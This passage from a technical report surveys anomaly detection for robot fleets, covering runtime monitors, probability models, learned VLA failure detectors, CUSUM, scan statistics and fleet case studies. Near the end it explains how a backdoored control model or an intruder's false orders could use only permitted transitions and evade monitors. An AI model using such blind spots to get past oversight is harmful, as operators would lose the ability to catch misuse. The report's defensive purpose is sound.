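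The operator therefore needs evidence from something the intruder does not control. Many robots have a separate safety controller, a simple computer that can cut power to the motors, but its reports need protection too. In VDA's interface, the safety status is part of the ordinary state message, so an intruder who can alter the message can alter the status. A safety controller with its own cryptographic key could sign its reports. The main computer could still withhold them, but the server would detect that they were missing. Attestation, cryptographic evidence of which software a machine is running, can also help.

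Equipment around the robot provides other evidence. A charging dock can measure whether it is supplying current, so a robot that reports it is charging while its dock supplies nothing is worth checking. Doors and lifts can record when they open for a robot, and cameras in a warehouse or on a street can show where it is. This equipment doesn't help if the intruder has taken it over too, which could happen if it shares a network and passwords with the robots.

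Robots can report what they see other robots doing. If one robot's camera shows a second robot in the road while the second reports that it is docked, at least one of them is wrong. This check works well when few robots are compromised, but badly against a compromise that spreads by short-range radio, because the nearby robots that could observe a compromised one are also the most likely to be compromised.

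Network records are harder for a robot to falsify than its own telemetry. A mobile operator knows which masts a robot has used and how much data it has sent. These records can expose a robot that reports being idle when it has crossed the city or sent several gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. They are too coarse to reveal a robot that is only driving too fast.

An operator can detect widespread false reporting by checking a small random sample of robots. If 400 of the 4,000 robots are sending false reports and staff compare 40 randomly chosen robots with outside evidence, the sample has about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 400. If only four robots are sending false reports, the chance is about 4%. Spot checks are therefore much better at detecting mass compromises than isolated ones, provided that the outside evidence is good enough to expose a false report.

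### Privacy in homes and access to the data

A home robot's records can reveal private details even without camera images. If a vacuum cleaner always starts just after the last person leaves, its transition times show when the home is empty. Its configuration may include a map of the rooms.

The maker needs far less data to detect a mass change. It could notice a faulty update by counting how often robots stop, grouped by software version and region, without collecting addresses or maps. It would need detailed recordings from only a few affected robots, and could ask their owners for permission first. Collecting less would make some causes slower to find, such as a fault that occurred only on dark carpets, if the maker had no pictures of the floor.

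The maker is often not the only organisation with access to a robot's data. Canonical's *What is COS for robotics* says customers can run the telemetry server themselves or pay Canonical to run it. Foxglove, whose software stores and displays robot data, has a version for customers' own infrastructure that sends Foxglove only metadata. In another version, Foxglove keeps an index of the decoded contents of messages. That index could be sensitive if it covered a home robot's positions.

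People who are allowed to view a robot's data may also be able to control the robot. Aguiar Noury notes that the Foxglove page for viewing this data has basic support for driving the robot from the browser. An employee who only needs to count stops should not have access to the live camera or the controls.

The broker needs particular care because MQTT allows one subscription to cover many topics. AWS recommends such subscriptions for monitoring all devices at once, together with access rules that limit each user to certain topics. If those rules are missing or wrong, a person with one valid login may read the messages of every robot in the fleet, as happened with DJI's Romo vacuum cleaners.

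False reports are also harder to expose in a home. There is usually no second robot or independent camera to check them against, and the best network records are in the household's own router. To use those records, the maker would have to ask for data about everything else the household does online.

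## How can an abnormal change of state be recognised on one robot?

To recognise abnormal behaviour in a robot's records, a detector needs a definition of normal behaviour. An engineer can write the definition, a program can work it out by counting what happened in old logs, or a neural network can learn it from examples.

| Family | Input | Raises an alarm when |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | State transitions and commands, as they happen | An event breaks a rule |
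| Probability models | State transitions and their times | A transition, sequence or wait is too improbable |
| Learned detectors | Motor readings, camera images or the internal values of a control model | A score passes a threshold |

### Written rules

In runtime verification, a program called a monitor checks whether events from a running system satisfy a formal rule. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) explains that the monitor can do this while the robot works or afterwards, from a log.

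The simplest rule is a list of allowed transitions, such as the delivery robot's state diagram. The monitor raises an alarm at any transition that is not on the list. This misses some dangerous sequences in which each transition is allowed. For example, if the robot fails its self-check after a safety stop, it changes to "waiting for help". If a remote operator then approves a new route, it changes back to "moving" and travels along the pavement again despite having failed its self-check.

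A rule against this would be: "After a safety stop, the robot must not start moving until it has passed a self-check." In linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events, it becomes:

G(stop → (¬start W pass))

G means "at every point in the record", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". W, the "weak until", means that the condition on its left must hold until the event on its right occurs, or for ever if it never does.

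A monitor for this rule stores a single value, locked or unlocked, so it does not have to reread the log. A safety stop sets the value to locked, and a passed self-check sets it to unlocked. If the robot starts moving while the value is locked, the monitor raises an alarm.

| Time | Event | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05:00 | A dog runs in front of the robot (stop) | Locked |
| 11:05:03 | The self-check succeeds (pass) | Unlocked |
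| 11:05:04 | The robot drives on (start) | Unlocked, no alarm |
| 12:40:10 | A person comes too close (stop) | Locked |
| 12:40:14 | The self-check fails, and the robot waits for help | Locked |
| 12:43:30 | A remote operator approves a new route (start) | Alarm |

The alarm has almost no detection delay, but the robot is already moving when it is raised. To prevent the movement, the monitor has to intercept the command. Paltrinieri and Ferrando built such a monitor for ROS and tried it on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. One program controlled the driving and another the arm, and neither had complete information about the robot. The monitor's rules allowed driving only with the arm folded or in a carrying position, and forbade new arm movements and opening the gripper during a drive. In one test the robot picked up a box, set off, and after two metres received a command to open its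 gripper. It dropped the box when there was no monitor, but when the monitor blocked the command, it kept hold of the box and drove on. The researchers ran only two such scenarios and did not intend them as an exhaustive test.

A monitor can reject a command that the robot has not yet accepted. Once the robot has accepted it, the monitor must send a cancellation. If the monitor only blocked the robot's progress messages, the robot would carry on and the program in charge would stop receiving updates.

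Monitoring also takes time. In Paltrinieri and Ferrando's benchmark, which used small calculations in place of robot tasks, monitored runs took a median of 6.5 times as long as unmonitored ones. However, the monitor typically added only about 5 to 17 milliseconds per task, which hardly matters for a ten-second drive. The benchmark's checker approved every event without evaluating a rule, so real rules would add to this time.

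Rules can include time limits. "A robot that waits for help must move again within ten minutes" becomes G(wait → F≤10 min start), where F means "at some later point". Without the limit, no finite log could show a violation, because the robot might still start later. To check the limit, the monitor needs its own clock, because a monitor that ran only when a message arrived might never report a robot that stayed still.

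Written rules miss any behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. They also depend on the robot detecting events correctly, so a rule about closed lanes fails if the car does not recognise that a lane is closed. Even correct readings must be converted into the terms the rule uses. In the simulated robot, the monitor had to calculate from the joint positions whether the arm was folded, and an error in that calculation would have made the rule useless.

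Some rules also need a threshold that is hard to choose. Nine requests for help in a morning are suspicious, but an engineer might not know whether to set the limit at four or eight. Old logs can help the engineer decide.

### Probability models of transitions

A Markov model is a table of the probability of each next state, given the current one. To estimate it, a program counts the transitions in a log and divides each count by the number of times the robot left that state. Eight weeks of one delivery robot's log might give these invented figures:

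| From | To | Count | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docked | Moving | 920 | 1 | 0 |
| Moving | Stopped by its safety system | 3,000 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Moving | Docked | 920 | 0.23 | 2.1 |
| Moving | Waiting for help | 80 | 0.02 | 5.6 |
| Stopped by its safety system | Moving | 2,997 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Stopped by its safety system | Waiting for help | 3 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Waiting for help | Moving | 83 | 1 | 0 |

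The last column gives the surprise of each transition in bits, calculated as −log₂ of its probability. Each extra bit means the transition is half as likely. A probability of 0.02 gives 5.6 bits and one of 0.001 gives 10 bits. Using the logarithm lets us add the surprises of successive steps instead of multiplying their probabilities.

The detector raises an alarm when the surprise passes a threshold. With a threshold of 9 bits, it would have raised three alarms for this robot in eight weeks, all for failed self-checks. At that rate, 4,000 such robots would produce more than 200 alarms a day.

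The probabilities of rare transitions are uncertain. Three failed self-checks in 3,000 stops give an estimate of 0.001, but the true probability could plausibly be between a fifth of that and three times that, so the surprise could be between about 8.4 and 12.2 bits. Pooling the logs of many robots gives better estimates but can hide differences between them.

A transition that never occurred in the log would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprise. The usual remedy is to add one to every count. A robot that went directly from docked to stopped by its safety system would then score 9.9 bits (a probability of 1 in 923), hardly more than the 9.6 bits of a failed self-check (now 4 in 3,003). Going directly from docked to a safety stop should be impossible, while a failed self-check is only rare, so it makes sense to keep the list of allowed transitions alongside the model.

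A sequence can be abnormal even if every step in it is normal. Suppose a navigation fault makes the robot repeatedly turn back soon after it leaves its dock, so the log shows docked, moving, docked, moving, docked. No step has more than 2.1 bits of surprise, and neither does a whole aborted round. An ordinary round includes several safety stops and averages about 4 bits. A detector that adds up surprise would therefore rate the faulty rounds as more normal than the good ones.

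The model fails here because it doesn't account for what the robot was doing before it started moving. A table based on the last two states can distinguish a robot that has just left its dock from one that has been out for a while. If robots that had just left went straight back in only 9 of 920 cases, each aborted round scores 6.7 bits. Three in a row score 20 bits, compared with an average of at most about 12 bits for three ordinary rounds.

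Longer histories need more data. With four states, there are up to 12 histories of two states and up to 324 of five states, and many of the longer ones would hardly occur in eight weeks.

A neural network can take the history of a whole mission as its input. In *High-Level Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning And Spurious Behavior Detection*, Salanova, Roche and colleagues (2025) trained one on simulated robot teams. They wrote the teams' missions, such as visiting several places in a fixed order, in linear temporal logic (LTL). In the faulty runs, a team might visit places in the wrong order or enter an area before meeting the conditions for entry, although each robot's own movements could look correct. The network was 88.3% accurate on violations of the core mission and 66.8% accurate on what the researchers call constraint-based adaptive anomalies. Guessing would give about 50%, because they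 used equal numbers of normal and faulty runs. A rule monitor with the mission formula and a correct log would catch every visit in the wrong order, so such a network is mainly useful where nobody has written the formula down.

The time a robot spends in a state, its dwell time, is further evidence. In Wuhan, it was ordinary for each car to go from moving to stopped, but not to stay stopped for an hour or more. Suppose that 2% of the delivery robot's safety stops last longer than 30 seconds and 0.1% last longer than three minutes. A stop then scores 5.6 bits after 30 seconds and 10 bits after three minutes. The score rises even when no new event occurs, so this detector also needs a clock. It would probably have flagged the cars in Wuhan within minutes, as long as the server had received reports of their stops.

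All these models use changes of state and the times between them. A robot that drives over a flower bed stays in the moving state throughout, so its surprise score does not change. To detect what goes wrong within a state, a program needs more detailed data.

### Learned detectors on sensor data

Counting also works on motor readings. Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud (2026), in *Geometric Attractor Monitoring*, studied 21 of about 5,000 robots at a car manufacturer, using up to three years of data. Five times a second, they recorded the difference between the commanded and measured torque (turning force) of each joint. Three successive readings give a point in a three-dimensional grid, and the program marks every cell the robot visits while healthy. The health score is the share of the last 5,000 readings, covering about 17 minutes, that fall in unmarked cells.

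This simple method scored 0.70 on a combined measure of quality, against 0.66 for the best alternative and between 0.40 and 0.60 for the neural networks. The researchers think the networks did badly because they average over very different modes, such as waiting and holding a heavy load. However, the result is based on only five breakdowns. The measure also gives higher scores to indicators that rise steadily as a part wears out, which is a different task from detecting a sudden change.

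Another approach is to predict what the robot will do next and measure the error. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis et al., 2026) does this for a robotic crane with a human operator, using only external cameras. One neural network predicts the crane's next position from its recent movements and the operator's commands. Another estimates hidden properties, such as the strength of each motor. The detector raises an alarm if either the prediction error or the estimated properties differ too much from their values in normal reference runs. External cameras could also help to expose a compromised robot that sends false telemetry.

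The team tested AWARE on 240 real runs. Eighty were normal, 40 included a blow to the load or its cable, and in 120 the team slowed one motor to 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. They measured average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds that catch few or many of the anomalies. A random signal scored 0.17. With cameras alone, AWARE scored 0.77 and the best competing method 0.61. With precise motion tracking, the scores were 0.93 and 0.90, so AWARE's advantage was larger with the less precise camera data.

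After a motor slowed down, the estimate of its strength took about four seconds to settle. With camera data alone, the estimate then identified the correct motor in 88% of cases. A large prediction error is enough to trigger the alarm, even before this diagnosis is complete.

### Detectors inside a learned control model

Some robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the apple in the bowl", into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed 80% to 90% of the time on familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% on new ones. A detector that needs examples of every task is therefore of little use. *SAFE* describes one that works across tasks.

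One failure detector for vision-language-action (VLA) models uses the values in the model's last layer, a long list of numbers computed from the image and the instruction. When a VLA was failing, these numbers tended to fall in the same region whatever the task was. For example, if the robot dropped a pot halfway through a task, they moved into that region soon after. A small neural network learns to recognise the region from past runs labelled "success" or "failure", and produces a failure score at every step. The labels don't need to include when each failed run went wrong.

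The researchers set the threshold using conformal prediction. They recorded the scores of successful runs and chose a threshold that varies over the run, so that only a chosen share of successful runs would cross it at any point. If that share is 5%, at most 5 in 100 new successful runs should cause a false alarm. This guarantee holds only if the new runs resemble the recorded ones.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines detection delay as the detection time minus the failure time. The detection time is when the score first reaches the threshold. The failure time is when the robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone has to intervene. The delay is negative if the alarm comes before the failure.

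*SAFE* uses 780 runs of a real Franka robot arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, as well as runs in simulation. On simulated tasks that the detector had not been trained on, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one in 78% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The best baseline reached 74% just by measuring how close the model's internal values were to those from earlier failures and successes. Much of the useful information therefore seems to be in those values, and the extra network seems to add rather little. One version of the *SAFE* detector also performed best on the real arm. In the illustrated failures, its alarm came after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper. In simulation, some alarms may have come before the failure.

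The check takes less than a millisecond. Other detectors have the VLA generate several possible movements and measure how much these differ, but generating ten movements instead of one slowed the two models tested by factors of 1.5 and 2.2.

Later work supports the use of internal values. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) compared detectors on 600 VLA runs and found that those based on internal values performed best overall. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a method that needs no examples of failure and checks whether the internal values are unusual compared with the training data, and whether successive plans agree. A VLA typically plans a short series of movements, carries out some of them and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. If one plan moves the arm left and the next moves it right at the same moment, something may be wrong.

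An alarm is only useful if the response to it helps, and *RESCUE* (2026) argues for testing detectors together with the interventions they trigger. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) had already done this with a robot arm that reaches for a door handle. The detector compares each image from the arm's camera with 3,700 images from normal operation and raises an alarm if even the most similar one is too different. The robot then pauses, shifts slightly or starts again.

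When the researchers disturbed the robot, for example by putting a hand in front of the handle, it succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with the detector and none of 20 without it. In a second task, putting an apple-like object into a bowl, it succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts with the detector and 12 of 25 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The detector also made many mistakes. On 467 separate test images, it caught 79 of the 96 anomalies and wrongly flagged 28 of the 371 normal images. At 15 images a second, it would raise about one false alarm every second if these errors were evenly spread, but many came from images blurred by the robot's own movement. In one case, the detector missed the arm colliding with the door handle.

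### Limits of the tests

In most of these experiments, the researchers caused the faults themselves by slowing a motor, covering a camera or changing a simulated mission. Real faults are harder to collect. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) explains that it may take hundreds of drone flights to encounter one natural anomaly, and that provoking one can cause an accident. Existing drone datasets therefore rely mainly on faults injected into simulated data. Its dataset contains over 52 hours of data from 1,396 real flights without artificial faults.

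Tests also contain far more failures than an ordinary working day. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failed runs and wrongly flags 5% of successful ones. If half of all runs fail, as in *SAFE*'s experiments on the real arm, 94% of the detector's alarms are correct, but if one run in 100 fails, only 14% of them are correct.

Detectors can perform much worse on ordinary vehicle data than in the laboratory. *ECoLAD* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2026) tested ten detectors on a recording from a car in which about 2% of the data were anomalous. On a measure close to average precision, the best detector, a simple method based on histograms, scored 0.064, while random guessing would score 0.022. Limiting one neural network to a single processor thread cut its speed to about a sixth but barely changed its accuracy. This was on a laptop, and a car's built-in computer may be slower. Because the test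 used a single recording, it is better evidence about speed than about which detector a fleet should use.

Rare but normal behaviour is another common problem. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues warn that some standard methods flag any rare reading as suspicious and so misclassify an infrequent heavy task as a mechanical fault. A delivery robot's first day in snow would cause the same problem. Beddow and colleagues expect false alarms if a mobile robot moves onto new terrain, because their reference runs rely on fixed conditions.

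A legitimate update can make the definition of normal out of date. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues acknowledge that a factory robot's map of healthy cells no longer applies if an engineer reprograms the robot for a new job. A detector trained on a VLA's internal values probably needs retraining whenever the VLA does, because the same values may no longer mean the same thing.

Relearning what is normal after each update can hide a fault that the update introduced. Suppose a faulty update makes the delivery robot ask for help twice as often, so that the probability of going from moving to waiting for help rises from 0.02 to 0.04. If the operator re-estimates the table from the following weeks' data, each request scores 4.6 bits instead of 5.6, so it looks less abnormal than it did before the fault. Keeping the old table for comparison would avoid this.

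Dangerous behaviour that uses only permitted transitions is the hardest to detect. If an intruder gives the delivery robot a false order, the robot goes from docked to moving, a transition with a surprise of zero bits. It then drives smoothly, stops for pedestrians and passes its self-checks. A detector like *SAFE* would not help much, because it estimates whether the robot will fail at its task, and this robot is successfully carrying out the intruder's task. The same applies to a control model with a hidden trigger, if it competently carries out the wrong task once the trigger appears.

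To catch the false order, a monitor must check what the journey is for. It could stop the robot from leaving unless the journey matches a paid order in the shop's own records. This works only if the intruder cannot also add orders to those records.

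## How small a change can be detected across a whole fleet?

A detector that judges robots one at a time will sometimes flag a healthy one, and these false alarms add up in a large fleet. Suppose a detector tests each of the invented fleet's 4,000 robots once a minute, and a healthy robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each test. The detector would run 5.76 million tests a day (4,000 × 1,440) and raise about 58 false alarms. Each robot would cause only one about every 69 days, but staff who looked into every alarm would spend most of their time on healthy machines.

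The number of alarms is therefore a better signal of a mass change than any single alarm. If false alarms are independent, their daily number has a standard deviation of about 8, so 100 alarms in a day would be far outside the normal range. Counts over shorter periods can be even more revealing. The fleet averages 0.04 false alarms a minute, so four or more in the same minute would occur by chance about once in 19 years. An operator could wake an engineer for four alarms in one minute and leave single alarms to the maintenance team.

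### Adding up small excesses

The fleet's 200 unexplained stops a day can be treated in the same way. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when a day's count exceeds a fixed limit, such as 242 stops, three standard deviations above the average. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, credit this kind of rule to Shewhart, a pioneer of industrial quality control. The rule is easy to use, but it can be very slow to detect a small change because it uses only the latest count. Five consecutive days of 225 stops each would not trigger it, although such a run is very unlikely by chance.

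The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one day to the next. To build one, the operator first chooses the rise it wants to detect, for example from 200 to 240 stops a day. If the average is λ, the Poisson probability of counting *x* stops is e^(−λ) λ^*x* / *x*!. Dividing the probability for 240 by the probability for 200 gives 1.2^*x* × e^(−40), and the logarithm of this ratio is the day's score:

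score = 0.1823*x* − 40

The score is positive if the day had 220 or more stops, and negative otherwise. The detector adds each day's score to a running sum *W* and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

*W*(today) = max(0, *W*(yesterday) + score)

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that such scores are negative on average before a change and positive after it. Here the averages are −3.5 and +3.8 a day. Without the reset, the sum would fall to about −1,290 over a healthy year, and after a fault began it would take most of another year to return to zero.

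The table shows six invented days. The fault begins on day 5.

| Day | Stops | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | −4.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 223 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 204 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 198 | −3.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 238 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 239 | 3.6 | 7.0 |

With a threshold of 5.9, the CUSUM raises an alarm on day 6, although no day exceeded the fixed limit of 242. The threshold comes from Halme and Koivunen's bound, which says that the mean time between false alarms is at least e^*b* observations for a threshold *b*. Since e^5.9 is 365, the mean time here is at least a year.

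The detection delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average daily gain after the change, 5.9 / 3.76, or about a day and a half. The actual delay would be slightly longer because the count arrives only once a day. The alarm would come at the end of the first day in about a quarter of cases, and by the end of the second in about two thirds.

Reducing false alarms adds little delay. Allowing one every ten years instead of one a year raises the threshold to 8.2 and the delay to 2.2 days. Smaller changes take much longer to detect, as the next table shows. Each row uses a CUSUM designed for the rise listed in that row.

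| New average | Rise | Approximate delay with CUSUM | Average delay with the fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | 2% | 148 days | 233 days |
| 210 | 5% | 24 days | 72 days |
| 220 | 10% | 6 days | 15 days |
| 240 | 20% | 1.6 days | 2.3 days |

For a 20% rise, the fixed limit works nearly as well as the CUSUM, so the CUSUM is mainly useful for smaller changes. The threshold of 5.9 is stricter than necessary, especially for the smallest rises. A threshold that allowed exactly one false alarm a year would cut the delay for a 2% rise to roughly 50 days. Operators can find such a threshold by simulation or with software such as Knoth's *pois.cusum.arl*, which calculates the mean time between false alarms for Poisson counts.

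A fleet of 40 robots with 2 stops a day would need about 157 days to detect the 20% rise that the larger fleet detects in a day and a half. A shared fault can affect more robots in a large fleet, but the fleet also collects evidence of the fault faster.

### Forty stops within one hour

The rise to 240 adds 40 stops to each day, spread across the day. If a fault instead stops 40 robots within one hour and then disappears, that day's total is again about 240. The daily CUSUM reaches 3.8, which is below its threshold, and starts falling the next day, so it would probably never raise an alarm.

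An hourly count makes the fault obvious. If stops are spread evenly over the day, the fleet averages 8.3 an hour with a standard deviation of 2.9, and this hour has about 48. A limit of 25 would cause a false alarm roughly once in 50 years. A running count of the past 60 minutes would cross that limit about 25 minutes after the fault began, but it would give false alarms somewhat more often. A real operator would also need different limits for different hours, because meal-delivery robots, for example, are busier at lunchtime than at four in the morning.

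Hourly counts barely speed up detection of a lasting 20% rise, because the evidence builds up at the same rate per day. It therefore makes sense to run a short-term limit alongside a long-term CUSUM.

### Counting each software version separately

Suppose 200 of the robots have a new software version, and their combined stops double from 10 to 20 a day. The fleet's total rises from 200 to 210, an increase of only 0.7 standard deviations. For the 200 robots alone, the standard deviation is √10, or 3.2 stops, so the ten extra stops are about three standard deviations. A CUSUM on the group would detect the change in about a day and a half, while one on the whole fleet would take 24 days.

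Nobody knows in advance which group a fault will affect. It could be a software version, a city, a batch of cameras, or one version in one city, and an operator might easily watch 100 overlapping groups. If each group averages 10 stops a day and the alarm goes off at 20, one group gives a false alarm about every 290 days, but the 100 groups together give one about every three days.

The usual remedy is to require more evidence from each group before raising an alarm. To keep at least a year between false alarms across all 100 groups, the CUSUM threshold must rise from 5.9, the logarithm of 365, to 10.5, the logarithm of 36,500. The delay for the group of 200 robots then grows from 1.5 to 2.7 days, and with 10,000 groups it would be 3.9 days. An operator can therefore watch many groups without adding much delay, as long as it raises the threshold to match.

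Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that this does not make any particular alarm trustworthy. If nothing is wrong in any group and the operator waits for the first alarm, 100% of the groups it flags are false discoveries. A higher threshold only delays that alarm. This applies to any detector with a finite mean time between false alarms.

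One proposal is to limit the error in proportion to the time spent monitoring. The limit is the expected share of false discoveries divided by the expected monitoring time. An operator that expects to monitor for 30 days and accepts a 10% share of false discoveries would set the limit at 0.1/30, or 1 in 300 per day.

One of their methods also lowers the threshold when several groups show evidence together. If five of the 100 groups do, each needs a CUSUM value of about 8.9 instead of 10.5. This suits shared faults, which often affect several groups. Identifying the affected groups can still take more evidence than detecting a change somewhere in the fleet, so an operator might sensibly raise a general alarm first and then work out which robots are affected.

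Group membership also changes whenever a robot installs an update. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) develops methods that limit the share of false discoveries in networks that change in this way.

The best method depends on how widely the change is spread. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 data streams and changed 1, 25, 50 or all of them, keeping the total strength of the change the same. Methods designed for changes in few streams were fastest when one stream changed. As more streams changed, they lost this advantage, and a method that assumes small changes in many streams became more competitive. An operator cannot know which kind of fault will come next, which is a reason to run one method of each kind.

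### Comparing each robot with its peers

All these methods compare the present with the past. A detector can also compare robots with one another. *Scalable Anomaly Detection in Large Homogenous Populations* (2013) distinguishes this approach from change detection. A robot that brakes twice as often as it did last month may only have moved to a hilly district. If the other robots there brake just as often, it is probably working normally.

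*A general anomaly detection framework for fleet-based condition monitoring of machines* (Hendrickx, Meert and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that measures how similar each pair of machines is, sorts the machines into clusters and treats small clusters as suspicious. The method needs no historical data, but it assumes that most machines are healthy, that the machines are doing similar work, and that they are in similar surroundings. An operator can often satisfy the last two assumptions by comparing only robots on similar routes.

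A mass change can break the first assumption. If a faulty update makes all 4,000 robots brake late, each one still matches its peers and the detector finds nothing. If the update has reached 60% of the fleet, the detector may flag the healthy 40% instead, because they are the minority. Peer comparison is therefore good at finding a small number of faulty robots, but to find a fault that affects most of the fleet, an operator needs to compare the robots with their past behaviour.

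### What happened with buses and aircraft

*Self-monitoring for maintenance of vehicle fleets* (Rögnvaldsson, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of peer comparison on 19 city buses in Sweden between August 2011 and August 2015. Each bus recorded more than 100 signals. For each signal, the researchers made a daily histogram, a summary of how often each value occurred, and a program measured how far each bus's histogram was from the most typical one in the fleet. The program flagged a bus if its average distance over 30 days was unusually large.

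The method found a fault that nobody had designed a detector for. Liquid had leaked into an electronic control unit and caused a short circuit, so the cooling fan constantly ran at full speed. One bus differed from the others in the first months of the study, apparently without its operator noticing. The difference disappeared after a workshop replaced the unit. A second bus later had the same fault. According to the researchers, the fault resulted from the position of the parts in the engine compartment, so other buses of the same design could have been at risk.

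The researchers initially set the threshold at a probability of 1 in 100,000. Across the whole fleet, this should have given less than one false alarm per signal in ten years, or up to about seven a year with 100 signals. In practice, the program found more deviations than there were faults. Some longer repairs kept a bus in a workshop for 10 to 15 days, and the program could flag it just because conditions there differed from those on the road. For a later comparison, the researchers chose the threshold that 10% of the measurements would exceed. In theory, only about one measurement in 900 should have exceeded it. Real faults explain some of this excess, but the actual rate was about 90 times the theoretical one, so the theoretical false-alarm rate can be a poor guide to what happens on real vehicles.

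The researchers also tested a method that learned each bus's normal behaviour from its first 200 days. Seasonal changes seemed to cause many of its alarms. Comparing buses with each other largely avoids such alarms because winter affects all the buses.

*Aircraft Anomaly Detection using Performance Models Trained on Fleet Data*, by Gorinevsky, Matthews and Martin, studies a much larger fleet of 188 Airbus A319 and A320 aircraft, which made about half a million flights in 2010 and 2011. Their program fitted a model of flight performance to the data and looked for flights, trends and aircraft that deviated from it. The researchers first set the thresholds so that 5% of normal data should exceed them. Extreme values were far more common than the theory predicted, so they raised the thresholds about tenfold to leave a manageable number of anomalies to examine. The remaining anomalies involved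 24 aircraft.

One of the anomalies the program found was in an aircraft whose right elevator, a control surface on the tail, was off by 1.5 degrees for about 400 flights in a row. The airline's existing monitoring, which checks whether selected values exceed fixed limits, had missed these anomalies.

No aircraft consistently stood out from the rest of the fleet. The researchers suspect that mixing two aircraft models made the normal range too wide, which is another reason to compare aircraft only with others of the same model.

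The most widespread anomaly affected 16 aircraft, whose recorded weight was repeatedly 100 times too high for the first 20 to 60 minutes of a flight. Nothing else about the aircraft changed, and the researchers attributed the anomaly to a fault in data collection. The same could happen in a robot fleet if an update changes how robots record stops. The recorded number of stops can then double overnight while the robots behave exactly as before. Before anyone stops the fleet, it is worth comparing that number with an independent source, such as the number of customer service calls.

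Both studies looked for faults in individual vehicles, so they do not show how quickly the methods would detect a mass change. They are better evidence about false alarms, and in both, the thresholds derived from theory were far too low.

### Clusters in space and time

A fault may affect robots that have no software version or hardware in common but are in the same place. Counting stops by district would split a cluster that lies on a boundary. A scan statistic, which epidemiologists use to look for disease outbreaks, avoids this by trying many overlapping windows. Each window covers a circle on the map and a period of time, and the windows differ in centre, radius and duration.

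For each window, the program compares the observed number of stops, *c*, with the expected number, *E*. If *c* is larger than *E*, the window's score is:

*c* ln(*c*/*E*) − (*c* − *E*)

Suppose a neighbourhood normally has 10 stops a day, or 0.83 in two hours, and one afternoon it has 8 in two hours. The score for that window is 10.9, but the fleet's total for the day is about 207, which nobody would notice. If the same cluster fell across two windows, with 4 stops in each and 0.83 expected in each, each would score only 3.1.

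Among thousands of windows, some will have high scores by chance. To allow for this, the program generates perhaps 999 artificial ordinary days, scans each one in the same way and records its highest score. If today's highest score exceeds all 999, a score that high should occur by chance on about one ordinary day in 1,000. The artificial days must be realistic. If they leave out the normal clustering of stops around schools and stations, the scan will keep flagging those places as unusual.

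Restricting the test to compact windows keeps the calculation manageable. Halme and Koivunen describe a more general test that runs a CUSUM for every possible set of affected streams, but even 20 districts would give more than a million sets.

### Weather, blackouts and other shared causes

Rain can make robots stop more often even when they have no fault. If heavy rain raises the number of stops by 30%, the invented fleet has 260 stops that day and a CUSUM score of 7.4. That is enough to trigger an alarm on every day of heavy rain.

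One correction is to predict the day's count from the weather, the hours driven and the calendar, and then look for a rise above the prediction. On a wet day with 260 expected stops, the detector would look for a 20% rise to 312, instead of a rise from 200 to 240. The operator should fit the prediction model to data from before the latest update. Otherwise, if the update has made robots mistake wet paving for a kerb, the model's prediction for rainy days may include the extra stops caused by that mistake.

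Another correction compares groups on the same day and needs no weather model. The 200 robots with the new version make up 5% of the fleet, so they should account for about 5% of the stops whatever the weather, if they work in the same places as the others. On a day with 260 stops, they should have about 13, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If they have 26, the difference is 3.7 standard deviations, and rain is a poor explanation. Like any peer comparison, this would miss a fault that affects both versions equally.

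Correcting for a known cause can hide a rise that still needs a response. During the San Francisco blackout, a model given data on the power cut might have predicted thousands of requests for help, and a detector that subtracted this prediction from the actual count would have raised no alarm while cars blocked junctions. The operator therefore needs the uncorrected count to decide whether to respond, and the corrected count to judge whether something other than the blackout is wrong.

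### When the counts mislead

In a real fleet, stops are correlated even without a fault, but the delays calculated so far assume that they are independent. Suppose that shared influences the model cannot predict raise the standard deviation of the daily total from 14 to 28. A CUSUM with the threshold of 5.9 would then give a false alarm every few weeks instead of less than once a year. If the operator adjusted the detector to the wider spread, detecting a 20% rise would take about four times as long, or six days.

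Chance variation is small relative to a very large count. The delivery robot in the earlier example made 3,000 safety stops in eight weeks, so 4,000 such robots would make about 214,000 a day. The Poisson standard deviation is 0.2% of that, so a 1% change would stand out within a day if chance were the only source of variation. But the weather and school holidays probably change the count by more than 1%. In a fleet this large, the smallest detectable change depends on how well the operator can predict ordinary variation, and adding robots no longer helps much.

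Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues object that CUSUM assumes stable conditions, while a factory robot constantly switches between waiting, moving and holding a load. They warn that CUSUM would raise false alarms at every switch. This is a strong objection to running CUSUM directly on motor readings, but it applies much less to a daily count over thousands of robots, because individual robots' switches average out.

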